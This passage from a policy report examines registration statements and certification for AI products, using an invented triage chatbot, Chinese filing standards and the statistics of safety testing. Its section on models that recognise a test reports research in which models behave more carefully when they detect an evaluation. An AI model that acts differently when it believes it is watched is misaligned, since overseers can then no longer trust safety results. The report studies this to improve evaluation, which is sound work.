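Test reports are the core of the statement. Annex IV requires the logs and all the reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and an explanation of why the measures suit the system. Requiring all the reports is important because a firm could otherwise make a bad product look good by running 20 tests and filing only the best three.

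Someone also has to decide which tests the firm runs. In 2024, McKernon and colleagues wouldn't have required any particular test, since they thought existing tests couldn't show that a model was safe. Developers would only have to share the results of the tests they chose to run, so a firm that tested less would have less to disclose. AI Now Institute describes a better arrangement at the FDA, where manufacturers design the studies but the agency approves the design. *Certified Safe* has a similar plan for AI, in which the regulator lists its requirements during training and the developer proposes an experiment for each, so the firm can't drop a test whose result it dislikes.

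The harm estimate should give the likelihood and severity of each expected harm, with the assumptions behind the figures. Under an approval system, the decision to allow or refuse the product depends mainly on this estimate, but neither list requires it in numbers. Annex IV requires the provider to identify the sources of risk and describe its risk management. A provider could comply by writing that missed emergencies are "unlikely", which gives an examiner nothing to weigh against the benefits.

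Safeguards are the filters, instructions and human checks that reduce the harm. The examiner needs test results with the safeguards on and off to see how much the system's safety depends on them. McKernon and colleagues would also ask how the developer protects the model's weights, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards. Annex IV covers cybersecurity and human oversight. A nurse who reviews the patient chatbot's advice is a safeguard only if she has time to read it.

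The monitoring plan explains how the firm will find out about harm after sale. McKernon and colleagues would ask which safety indicators the developer tracks, what level triggers a response, what the response is, and when the developer tells the government. With a good plan, an examiner can accept more uncertainty before sale, particularly if the firm can switch the product off remotely.

The last item is the signature of a senior officer. The chief executive, the top finance officers and most of the directors sign an American share registration, and they can be personally liable for false statements in it. The officer who signs an AI statement should have the power to stop the release. An engineer who can vouch for a test report may not have that power.

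### System cards

Developers of the most capable models already publish something similar voluntarily. Their system cards grew out of the "model card", a short standard report that researchers proposed in 2019. According to Brajovic and colleagues, the original had nine sections, including intended use, training data, test results and ethical considerations. System cards are much longer, often more than a hundred pages. The system cards for Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 models include tests of whether the model can help with biological weapons and hacking, and the risk level the company assigned under its own rules.

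| Item | Scherer's list | Annex IV | McKernon and colleagues | System cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version | Not listed | Yes, with its relation to earlier ones | Yes, grouped in families | Yes |
| Uses | Not listed | Intended purpose | A few sentences, with major alternatives | Usually, in general terms |
| Category with reasons | Not listed | No | No | The company's own risk level |
| Training data | Not listed | Origin, selection, labelling | Amount and type | In outline |
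| Compute | Not listed | Yes | Yes, within 10% | Rarely |
| Learning algorithm | Source code | Methods and goal | Architecture only | In outline |
| Safety tests | Environments and results | All reports, signed | Whatever the developer ran | Usually the fullest part |
| Harm in numbers | Not listed | Not required | No | Rarely |
| Monitoring plan | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Sometimes |

On most items, the Annex IV file comes closest to a full registration statement. The provider normally keeps it ready for the authorities instead of filing it, and a notified body reads it before sale only if the law requires outside assessment.

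System cards are public and contain more about dangerous abilities than any of the other three would require. But the company decides what to include and whether to publish at all. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it published no system card, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. California has since made part of the practice compulsory. Senate Bill 53 requires developers of the largest models to publish a report with each new model, and a system card can serve as the report.

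### China's filing for generative AI

China has the closest thing to a working registration statement for AI. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a provider whose generative AI service can shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a safety assessment and file with the authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains that providers file through the local cyberspace authority, a branch of the national internet regulator.

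A separate filing covers algorithms. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, trace it to 2022 rules on recommendation services that can shape opinion, such as short-video feeds. Providers of these services must file the algorithm and carry out a safety assessment. They submit the algorithm's type and their own assessment within ten working days of launch, so this filing is a notification. "Algorithm" here means the program that ranks or generates content, and the filing need not explain how the program learned.

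The filing for generative AI is far more demanding because a national standard sets out tests for it. The standard took effect on 1 November 2025, and *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is a full translation. It lists 31 risks in five groups. Eight concern political and other prohibited content, from subversion to pornography, and nine concern discrimination. Others include breaches of copyright, trade secrets and privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to services with higher safety requirements, such as medical information.

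The provider builds its own bank of at least 2,000 questions on these risks, with at least 50 on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. It needs another 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and must update all the banks every month. The assessment then uses samples:

| Check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Answers free of the 31 risks | 1,000 questions, judged by people, and 1,000, judged by software | 90% |
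| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of each type | 98% acceptable |

The provider must also reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, and repeat the assessment after important updates. The standard is only recommended, and CSET's translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts amid intense competition. But one of its stated purposes is to support the filing system, so a firm that wants to launch a public chatbot has good reason to follow it.

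Any certification scheme could borrow both refusal tests, one for answering when the system should refuse and one for refusing unnecessarily. A chatbot for patients that told everyone to see a doctor would never miss a heart attack, but it would be useless, and it would exceed a limit on unnecessary refusals.

The 90% pass mark is poorly suited to medical advice. In a bank of 2,000 questions, the provider needs only 40 on inaccurate or unhelpful answers, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20. A chatbot could fail all 20 and still score 98%. The standard requires medical services to have protection that suits the level of risk, but it sets no pass mark for that protection.

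The provider also writes the questions used to assess its model. The standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model during training, and doesn't expressly require the provider to keep those questions out of the final assessment. Officials guard against this by testing models themselves. The *Financial Times* reported in 2024 that officials had done so at one company's office, and that the company had failed its first attempt without learning clearly why. The process the government calls filing can therefore work much like approval, with criteria that are only partly published.

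By the end of 2025, 748 services had completed the national filing, 446 of them that year, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Another 435 applications had completed a simpler local registration, which is open to products that directly call a model already on file. The split between filing and registration resembles the division of work between a model's maker and the sellers of products built on it. The patient chatbot might need only the local registration if its provider used the model unchanged.

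The regulator announced another 48 services for January and February 2026, and Digital Policy Alert reports 72 more for March and April. If none were removed, the list had 868 services by the end of April. *人工智能月刊* (2026), the monthly bulletin of the Chinese law firm 植德律师事务所, reports that seven services that run on phones followed in July. It also reports that the regulator had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a clean-up campaign. Some of these may have broken rules on content rather than on filing, but there were so many that a list of under 1,000 services probably covers only part of the market.

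### A specimen statement

The statement below is for the patient chatbot. **The product, the company and every figure are invented.**

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identity | TriageTalk 2.3, by Example Health Ltd. Replaces version 2.2. Sold to clinics as a web page. |
| Uses | Advises adults with new symptoms to stay at home, see a doctor or call an ambulance. Foreseeable but unintended: questions about children, questions in Spanish. |
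| Category | High, because patients may delay emergency care on its advice. |
| Underlying model | A general-purpose model under its maker's own registration, trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. |
| Data and compute added | 40,000 past conversations from 12 clinics, 61% of them with men. About 10^20 operations. |
| Learning algorithm | Further training on the conversations, with higher rewards for answers that patients rated helpful. Weights fixed after sale. No test case came from the 12 clinics. |
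| Safety tests | 2,000 written cases of confirmed heart attack: 10 told to stay at home (0.5%). Nurses given the same cases: 14. 8,000 minor complaints: 400 told to call an ambulance (5%). |
| Not tested | Children, languages other than English, patients who suggest their own diagnosis. |
| Expected harm | 600,000 conversations a year, 3,000 of them about heart attacks. 15 patients a year told to stay at home, of whom about 2 die as a result. Assumes that patients describe symptoms as the written cases do. |
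| Safeguards | Emergency number on every screen. A fixed rule recommends an ambulance for any of 60 danger signs. Without the rule, 31 of the 2,000 heart-attack patients were told to stay at home. |
| Monitoring | Clinics report monthly on hospital admissions within 48 hours of advice to stay at home. The company suspends the product after more than 3 missed heart attacks in a month. |
| Signed | A. Example, chief executive, who has authority to stop the release. |

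This page gives an examiner enough to start work. The company rewarded answers that patients liked but never tested the chatbot on patients who suggest their own diagnosis, so nobody knows what it tells a man who thinks his chest pain is indigestion. The examiner would ask for a few hundred such cases before relying on the estimate of 15 patients a year. The examiner would also ask for separate heart-attack results for men and women, and would tell the company either to test the chatbot in Spanish or to make it decline questions in Spanish.

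## Turning safety tests into estimates of likelihood and severity

The invented TriageTalk statement predicts that the chatbot will tell 15 heart-attack patients a year to stay at home, and that about two of them will die. The forecast is based on 2,000 written cases, of which the chatbot got ten wrong. An examiner has to decide how reliable an estimate from ten errors is for 600,000 real conversations, and whether two deaths a year are too many.

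### Adding up the harms

The risk from one kind of harm is its likelihood times its severity. A product's total risk is the sum over all its harms:

risk = (likelihood of harm 1 × severity of harm 1) + (likelihood of harm 2 × severity of harm 2) + …

The severities need a common unit, usually money. Suppose a death counts as $10m, which is in the range American agencies use, and delayed treatment that still comes in time costs a patient $100,000. TriageTalk also sent 5% of minor complaints to an ambulance. If 400,000 conversations a year concern minor complaints, that is 20,000 unnecessary ambulances a year, at perhaps $500 each.

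| Harm | Cases a year | Severity | Risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death after advice to stay at home | 2 | $10m | $20m |
| Late treatment, patient survives | 13 | $100,000 | $1.3m |
| Unnecessary ambulance | 20,000 | $500 | $10m |
| Total | | | $31.3m |

The unnecessary ambulances account for almost a third of the total, which a reader of the statement might not have guessed. A provider has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid one missed heart attack, whether or not it puts a price on a death. People can reasonably object to setting that price, but doing so makes the decision visible.

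### The risk matrix and what it hides

Many firms skip the multiplication and use a risk matrix, a grid that turns a likelihood band and a severity band into a rating. A simple one might look like this:

| | Under $1,000 per case | $1,000 to $1m | Over $1m |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 a year | Medium | High | High |
| 10 to 1,000 a year | Low | Medium | High |
| Fewer than 10 a year | Low | Low | Medium |

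The grid rates all three of TriageTalk's harms "medium", although the largest is 15 times the smallest. It can also rank a smaller harm above a larger one. If 1,100 patients a year each paid $2,000 for a scan they didn't need, the grid would rate that $2.2m harm "high", while the ambulances, at $10m, would stay at "medium".

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) pointed out that organisations had widely adopted risk matrices with little research on whether they improve decisions. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells an example from Cox and his colleagues about two fuel leaks. The first spills an ounce five times an hour, and the second spills 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, the first would probably rate "medium" and the second "high", even though the first loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

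Vague bands also leave room for dispute over ratings. Krisper describes a car-safety standard in which one band covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those an average driver meets once a month or more. A situation met six times a year could go in either. Since a borderline change in the final rating can halve the cost of development, a firm has a good reason to argue for the lower band.

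Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tried a risk matrix on data about tainted blood transfusions, and they accept that a matrix can help people discuss which risks are high and which are low. That may be enough for a first meeting inside a firm, but a registration statement needs numerical estimates of likelihood and severity, because an examiner can't recover them from a rating of "medium".

Krisper would also have firms estimate a range for each input, then simulate many possible years to find how often losses exceed a given size. Even a simple version shows that if the true average is exactly two deaths a year, chance alone will produce five or more deaths in about one year out of 19. An authority that knows this in advance is less likely to misread one bad year.

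### What a clean test allows

Suppose the provider improves the chatbot and runs *n* new tests with no dangerous answer. The true rate of dangerous answers, *p*, could still be above zero. If the tests are independent, the chance that all of them come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench* gives the exact answer, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For more than a few dozen tests, this is very close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it when a side effect never appeared in their trials, but its absence doesn't show that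 the drug is free of it.

If 3,000 tests produce no dangerous answers, the provider can say with 95% confidence that the rate of dangerous answers is below 1 in 1,000. For a chatbot that handles 10 million consultations a year, the tests can't rule out up to 10,000 dangerous answers a year, though the true number might be zero.

| Clean tests | Highest rate still plausible | Dangerous answers that rate allows in 10 million consultations |
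|---|---|---|
| 520 | 1 in 174 | 57,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 300 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1 million | 10 |

The first row is the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared eight public test sets using this kind of arithmetic. Kaur works at the research lab of APIsec, a security company, and the paper claims no new mathematics. A run on AdvBench with no harmful responses is strong evidence that a model's harm rate is below 1 in 100, because a model with a rate of 1 in 100 would pass by luck only 0.5% of the time. A model with a rate of 1 in 1,000 would pass 59% of the time. The largest of the eight sets has 2,100 questions, so none could support a claim that the harm rate is near 1 in a million.

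A provider can get a much tighter estimate by concentrating its tests on dangerous cases. TriageTalk expects one conversation in 200 to be about a heart attack, or 50,000 out of 10 million. If the provider runs all 3,000 tests on heart-attack cases and finds no failures, the limit of 1 in 1,000 applies to those 50,000 conversations and allows up to 50 missed heart attacks. But the provider has to know how common heart attacks are among its users, and the result covers only heart attacks, so the chatbot might still give dangerous advice about a child who has swallowed tablets.

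The tests must also be independent, and they rarely are. Suppose the 3,000 questions are 300 cases, each worded in ten ways. A chatbot that handles one wording correctly will probably handle the others too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions per case and *ρ* measures how alike the answers within a case are. With ten versions and a *ρ* of 0.1, the 3,000 tests count as about 1,580 independent tests, and the limit rises to roughly 1 in 530.

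Firms are also unclear about what they are counting. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which listed four bad results among 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, and for one prompt about half were bad. Since it didn't report how many of the 1,640 answers were bad, outsiders can't calculate the rate of bad answers, which is what users experience.

When a test does find failures, the same mathematics gives a range. Ten errors in 2,000 cases are consistent with a true rate between about 0.24% and 0.92%. TriageTalk's estimate of 15 patients a year therefore becomes a range of 7 to 28, which the statement should give.

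### Who grades three million answers

A doctor can read 3,000 answers, but probably not three million, so providers use another AI model as a judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, show how to allow for the judge's mistakes. People grade a small sample, which reveals how often the judge flags a bad answer (its true positive rate) and how often it flags a good one (its false positive rate). The provider then converts the limit on real failures into a limit on flags:

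limit on flags = false positive rate + (true positive rate − false positive rate) × limit on failures

The pass mark must be somewhat stricter than this, since the two rates come from a sample and may be off.

The main illustration of the method uses a failure limit of 25%, with 100 answers graded by people and 10,000 by the judge. Dangerous medical advice needs a far lower limit, which requires far more human grading. Suppose the judge flags 90% of dangerous answers and 2% of safe ones, and the limit is 1 in 1,000. The judge would flag 2% of answers from a perfect chatbot, which never gives dangerous advice, and 2.09% from a chatbot exactly at the limit. Telling the two apart requires a very precise estimate of how often the judge flags safe answers. People would have to grade nearly 70,000 safe answers to give even the perfect chatbot a 50% chance of passing.

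It would be cheaper to use the judge as a filter. In three million tests it would flag about 60,000 safe answers, and people could check the flagged answers by hand. If they found no dangerous answers, and the judge catches 90% of them, the upper limit on the rate of dangerous answers would be about 1.1 in a million. The 90% figure would also need to be tested, using planted dangerous answers.

### Tests that don't resemble real use

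The bound of 3/*n* applies only to questions like those in the test. Kaur notes that without some assumption connecting test questions to real ones, a test with no failures places no limit on harm in use. The model might fail on a type of question that is very rare in the test but makes up almost all real use.

TriageTalk was not tested on patients who suggest a harmless explanation for their symptoms, so its estimated miss rate could be much too low. If one in five real heart-attack patients suggests one, and the chatbot misses 5% of those patients because it tends to agree with them, its overall miss rate would be 1.4% (0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 5%), or 42 patients a year instead of 15. A larger test that still left out these patients would make the original estimate more precise but would not correct it.

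Kaur measured one such gap by comparing AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real questions people typed to chatbots. The test questions resembled each other about three times as much as they resembled the real ones. This difference is less serious than it sounds, because both sets imitate attackers, while the real questions mostly came from ordinary users. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

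The patient chatbot's provider has a better source of test cases in the 40,000 past conversations it already holds. With patients' permission, it could keep some of them out of training and use them for testing. Hospital records would show which patients had heart attacks. A short trial in a few clinics, with a nurse reading every answer, would supply more cases. The provider of a new general-purpose model has no such records, since its customers haven't yet decided what to use it for.

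### A proposed certificate of failure rates

*Certified Safe* modeled licensing on aviation, and Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, also borrow aviation's numbers. They object that the EU, the United States and China all ask for acceptable risk, but no major framework defines it as a quantity. In their scheme, a public authority first sets the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. The developer then estimates the failure rate with two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and receives a certificate if the upper limit of the estimate is low enough.

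RoMA takes one input, such as a photograph of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare. For each copy, the network under test gives every possible answer a confidence score, and RoMA records the highest score for a wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), RoMA calculates how often one would be high enough to cause a mistake. If they don't, it applies a mathematical transformation to try to make them fit. gRoMA repeats this for many photographs, averages the results and adds a margin of error calculated with Hoeffding's inequality.

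RoMA can estimate the likelihood of failures too rare to appear in the sample. Counting failures directly would take millions of copies to observe a one-in-a-million mistake, but RoMA fits a bell curve to a few thousand near-misses and extends it to events that rare. The estimate is therefore accurate only if the curve has the right shape at its far end, where there are no data.

Levy and Perl report that on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 artificial neurons, RoMA's estimates were within 1% of the exact answer and took under 16 minutes, compared with hours for the exact method. For language models with random typing errors in their input, the scores often failed the test for a bell curve, even after the transformation. The estimates were still close, at 94.44% and 93.94% against true values of 94.61% and 93.84%. But Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee doesn't hold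 in such cases, so a certificate couldn't be based on those estimates.

These results fall far short of the precision that the scheme needs. The paper's main example is a car's automatic braking system, to which it applies aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours. The error in the language-model check, 0.17 percentage points, is more than a million times that limit. The paper describes how a developer would test the braking system, but it reports no measured failure rate and doesn't calculate how many photographs the limit requires. By Hoeffding's formula, the developer would need about 2.3 × 10^18 photographs to be 99% sure of a rate below one in a billion, even if the tool found no risk in any of them. Checking a billion photographs a second would take 73 years. The limit is also per hour while the tools work per photograph, so someone would have to convert one into the other.

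Two smaller gaps matter for certification. gRoMA starts from photographs that the network already classifies correctly, so its estimate leaves out pedestrians the network misses even in perfect conditions. The tools also cover only random disturbances, not deliberate attempts to make the system fail.

The first stage is still a good idea, and it doesn't depend on RoMA. If an authority publishes the limit before anyone runs a test, the developer can't choose a limit that its product happens to meet, and outsiders can repeat the test. Levy and Perl would also divide the total allowance among dangers such as glare, scratched lenses and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. The patient chatbot's provider could do the same with heart attacks, strokes and poisonings.

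### Why deliberate misuse has no fixed likelihood

Fraudsters can adapt their messages to get past a spam filter, whereas the symptoms of a heart attack don't change in response to a chatbot. Even if a filter catches 99.9% of last year's fraudulent invoices, a criminal can buy a copy, try different wordings until one gets through, and send that version to every office that uses the filter. The likelihood of failure for that message is then close to 100%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

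For a general-purpose model, the likelihood of serious misuse depends on how many people try, how often they get past the safeguards, and how often the model's help lets them succeed where they would otherwise have failed. A provider can test the last two, at least roughly, but not the number of people who will try, which could rise after a news report or when someone posts a working method online.

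Insurers can estimate the rate of deliberate acts such as burglary because there are many burglars and their numbers change slowly. Providers could do the same for common misuse such as fraud, once they have some experience of it. Nobody has a comparable record of terrorists using AI to make weapons, so a registration statement that put the likelihood at 0.0001% would present a guess as a measurement.

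For such dangers the statement should report what the provider can measure: how much the model helps a person with bad intentions, how long skilled attackers needed to defeat the safeguards, and how quickly the provider fixed the weakness. Kaur gives a way to weigh the attackers' results. Suppose a team of attackers would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. If the team fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold, as much as from 4,400 clean test questions at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. If the team would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, its failure is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. To know which kind of team it has hired, the provider must also test the team on a model with a known weakness. A hundred linked attempts by the same expert count as one trial, because each builds on the last.

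### Models that recognise a test

Another difficulty is that a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use "evaluation awareness". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark co-authored by UK AI Security Institute staff, reports that the most advanced models can often do this. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites 2025 experiments in which such models did substantially better than chance at this.

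Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models that anyone can download. They trained a simple detector on each model's internal activity to distinguish tests from ordinary use. The detector's best score was above 0.7 for every model. A score of 0.5 is guessing, and 0.7 means that the detector would rate a random test as more test-like than a random ordinary conversation 70% of the time. The detectors are far from perfect, but they show that even fairly small models carry some information about whether they are being tested.

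Recognising a test matters only if it changes a model's answers, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got better safety scores. Recognition may not have caused the refusals, since obviously harmful questions are both easier to refuse and easier to recognise as tests. But in other experiments it cites, directly altering the models' internal activity changed how often they complied with harmful requests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar result from Anthropic, which found that suppressing signs of test recognition in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 in some cases made the model more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it.

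In the same paper's experiments, models very rarely mentioned being tested, but the authors think it likely that models sometimes recognise a test without mentioning it. Searching a model's written reasoning can therefore reveal that it recognised a test but can't rule this out.

If a model is more careful whenever it detects a test, the statistics are less reliable than they would be with an unrepresentative set of questions. Three million clean answers may all result from the same shift in behaviour, and the 3/*n* rule would then describe only how the model behaves when tested. Asking more questions wouldn't help. The provider could draw its tests from real conversations, which would make them harder to detect, and could report how well the model tells its tests from ordinary use. An examiner should give little weight to a clean result from a test that the model recognises nearly every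 time. The spam filter doesn't have this problem because it is a small program that looks at words.

### Results with and without safeguards

TriageTalk missed 31 of the 2,000 heart-attack cases with its danger-sign rule switched off, compared with 10 when the rule was on. If an update accidentally disabled the rule, missed heart attacks would rise from 15 a year to about 46.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers of general-purpose models should report both results. Results without safeguards indicate how much harm could follow if users get round them, customers retrain the model or someone steals it, and results with safeguards indicate how well they work against the attacks that the testers tried. The two together lead to different decisions:

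| | Refuses dangerous requests reliably | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous abilities found | Probably safe to sell, even as a download | Probably safe now, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model |
| Dangerous abilities found | Sell only through a controlled interface, and guard the model against theft | Don't sell until the safeguards improve |

One study tried this on four models from 2024. Versions without safeguards weren't available, so it measured chemistry knowledge with about 400 multiple-choice questions that the models rarely refused, and compliance with 39 dangerous open-ended questions. GPT-4o complied with about half of the open-ended questions, and the other three with 10–15%. GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1 scored 70–75% on chemistry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. If a chemistry score of 60% counts as too dangerous, GPT-4o needed better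 safeguards before release and o1 needed protection from theft. If the threshold is 80%, all four could go on sale. The ranking matters little now that these models are old, and 39 questions are too few for precise rates. But the example shows that test results can't settle whether a model may be sold until someone has set a threshold.

In the survey, companies rarely reported results both with and without safeguards. Google reported results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards, and Anthropic reported its weapons results only for a version that seldom refused requests. OpenAI reported both for o1.

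A certification scheme could require refusal tests only where a model tested without safeguards proves dangerous, since it hardly matters whether a model refuses if it can't help anyone make a weapon. Bowen and colleagues answer that refusal results help to prepare for later, more capable models. That is useful to a government planning ahead, but it is a weak reason to hold up the sale of a harmless product. Testing without safeguards also requires the firm to create a version of the model that a thief would like to have. The firm can limit who has access to it, though, and the underlying model is worth stealing anyway, since a thief can often remove the safeguards.

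### How much risk is acceptable

Suppose the examiner trusts the estimate of two deaths a year. The provider could have a nurse read every piece of advice to stay at home, which would cost $1.5m a year and prevent one death a year. A second nurse could check the first nurse's work for another $1.5m a year and prevent one more death every ten years. Whether the provider must pay for either nurse depends on which principle the law adopts.

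A fixed limit is the simplest rule. The authority might allow the chatbot to miss up to 1% of heart attacks. TriageTalk would pass without any nurses, since the top of its range is 0.92%. Aviation allows one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours for functions such as flight control. Engineers can't check that by flying a plane for a billion hours, so they combine the known failure rates of separate parts, add backups, and trace every line of software to a requirement, which they can't do for a neural network. China's 90% pass mark is also a fixed limit, but it applies to test answers and includes no estimate of the harm that the other 10% would do.

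Comparing a system with an existing product avoids the need to choose a number. Nurses missed 14 of the same 2,000 cases, so the chatbot seems slightly better, but a difference of four could easily be luck. Kaur calculates that reliably detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% takes about 3,700 questions per product. Comparison also means accepting the existing product's flaws, and some products have nothing to be compared with.

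Under the principle "as low as reasonably practicable", common in British safety law, the provider must keep reducing a risk until the next step would cost far more than it is worth. The first nurse is clearly required, because $1.5m prevents $10m of harm. The second prevents only $1m of harm for the same price, but is probably required too, because the principle is deliberately weighted towards safety.

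Reasonableness, the standard in negligence law, weighs the same things more evenly. *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) lists four factors: how likely the harm is, how severe it is, what the precaution costs, and how much it reduces the product's usefulness. The first nurse passes this test and the second fails. The fourth factor could change the result even for the first nurse. If patients had to wait an hour for the nurse and some gave up, the delay might cause more deaths than the check prevented.

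| Principle | First nurse | Second nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of 1% missed | Not required | Not required |
| No worse than nurses alone | Not required | Not required |
| Reasonableness | Required | Not required |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Required | Probably required |
| As far as possible, whatever the cost | Required | Required |

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, used the wording in the last row, "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino call this wording unworkable, citing evidence from medical devices. In 2010 the Commission objected to a technical standard that let device makers consider cost. The notified bodies then reported that nobody knew how far to reduce risk before a device could go on sale. The rule appeared strict, but it led firms to hide the judgment that examiners most needed to see, and one trade publication advised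 them to keep their economic calculations in a separate document.

The final Act is a compromise. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible" through design, but only those risks that they can reasonably reduce, and the remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". The Act sets no number, but it requires providers to test against probability thresholds they have defined in advance, so each provider must choose its own.

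There are good reasons for that restraint. The same article covers toys, exam marking and border control, and no single rate would suit them all. Some harms, such as unfair treatment by the police, are hard to express as a rate. A fixed limit also leaves out benefits. A triage chatbot that misses 1.2% of heart attacks would fail the 1% limit, even where the alternative is no medical advice. Firms also tend to stop improving their systems once they meet a limit.

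But if the law gives no number, someone else has to set one. Fraser and Bello y Villarino doubt that engineers have the standing to decide how much harm society should accept, and note that firms gain by resolving doubts in favour of lower costs. The Commission wrote in 2000 that judging an acceptable level of risk is "an eminently political responsibility". If the chatbot's provider sets its own threshold at 2%, a notified body can call that unreasonable, but it has no official threshold to cite. Two notified bodies might also disagree, and the provider would go to the more lenient one.

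The arguments against a numerical limit are strongest for a law that covers every AI system, and much weaker for a single type of product whose failures can be counted. The legislator could leave the Act as it is and have regulators, after public consultation, set limits for particular products such as triage chatbots, with exceptions where patients have no other care. General-purpose models would have no overall limit, because nobody can list all the uses in which failures would have to be counted. Their developers would instead have to provide test results with and without safeguards.

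The limit should apply to the top of the estimated range, so that a firm can't pass by testing too little. Suppose the regulator set the limit at 0.7%, the rate at which nurses miss heart attacks. TriageTalk's observed rate is 0.5%, but its range reaches 0.92%, so it would fail. If its observed rate stayed at 0.5%, it would need about 7,000 cases to bring the top of the range below 0.7%. A chatbot that missed no heart attacks would need about 500.

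## Who examines the statement and who can refuse

A limit of 0.7% on missed heart attacks would keep TriageTalk off the market only if someone checked the provider's figures and had the power to stop the sale. The examiner could be the provider, an outside body that the provider pays, a public agency that approves products, or a security service that tests them for dangers to the state. They differ in independence, skill, speed and power to refuse, and none does well on all four.

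### The provider as its own examiner

For most of the uses listed in Annex III, the EU lets the provider carry out the conformity assessment itself, and no official reads the technical documentation before sale. Under this procedure, called internal control, the provider confirms that its quality management system meets the AI Act, checks its documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as the documentation describes. It then signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in the EU database.

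The exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition software, where the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully followed official standards. According to a recital, outside assessment was limited to this area at first because professional certifiers had experience of product safety, but not yet of systems that mark exams or rank job applicants.

An examiner inside the firm can see the system and every failed test, can question the people who built it, and has no backlog of other firms' products. But her employer wants to sell the product, and she can refuse it only if her managers let her. The rule also oddly lets the provider of the patient chatbot do its own assessment if the chatbot is high-risk only because it does emergency triage, but requires a notified body to assess it if it is a class IIa medical device, although it makes the same mistakes with the same patients in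 both cases.

Self-assessment works best when the requirements are precise, because two engineers who run the same test then reach the same verdict. The AI Act has requirements such as "an appropriate level of accuracy", which harmonised standards are supposed to turn into tests. In 2023 the European Commission asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, which is one reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. Until the standards exist, a provider that assesses its own system also decides what counts as passing.

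### Outside bodies that firms pay

A notified body can refuse a certificate, and the product then can't go on sale. The law bars the body from assessing products it helped to design or sell. But the provider chooses and pays the body, and can take its next product to a different one.

The medical device industry has had trouble with this arrangement. The French company PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women while the German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified its quality system. PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone and hid the evidence before inspections it knew were coming. French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the devices, though it had to act on signs of a problem. EU device law now requires surprise audits.

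Stricter rules then created a backlog. By October 2022, manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications for certificates under the new device law, and notified bodies had issued 1,990. Legislators extended the deadlines to 2027 and 2028 to keep useful devices from disappearing from hospitals. Many devices stayed on sale under the old rules because there were too few examiners to apply the new ones. AI products could face the same problem, especially since the same organisations will assess AI inside medical devices.

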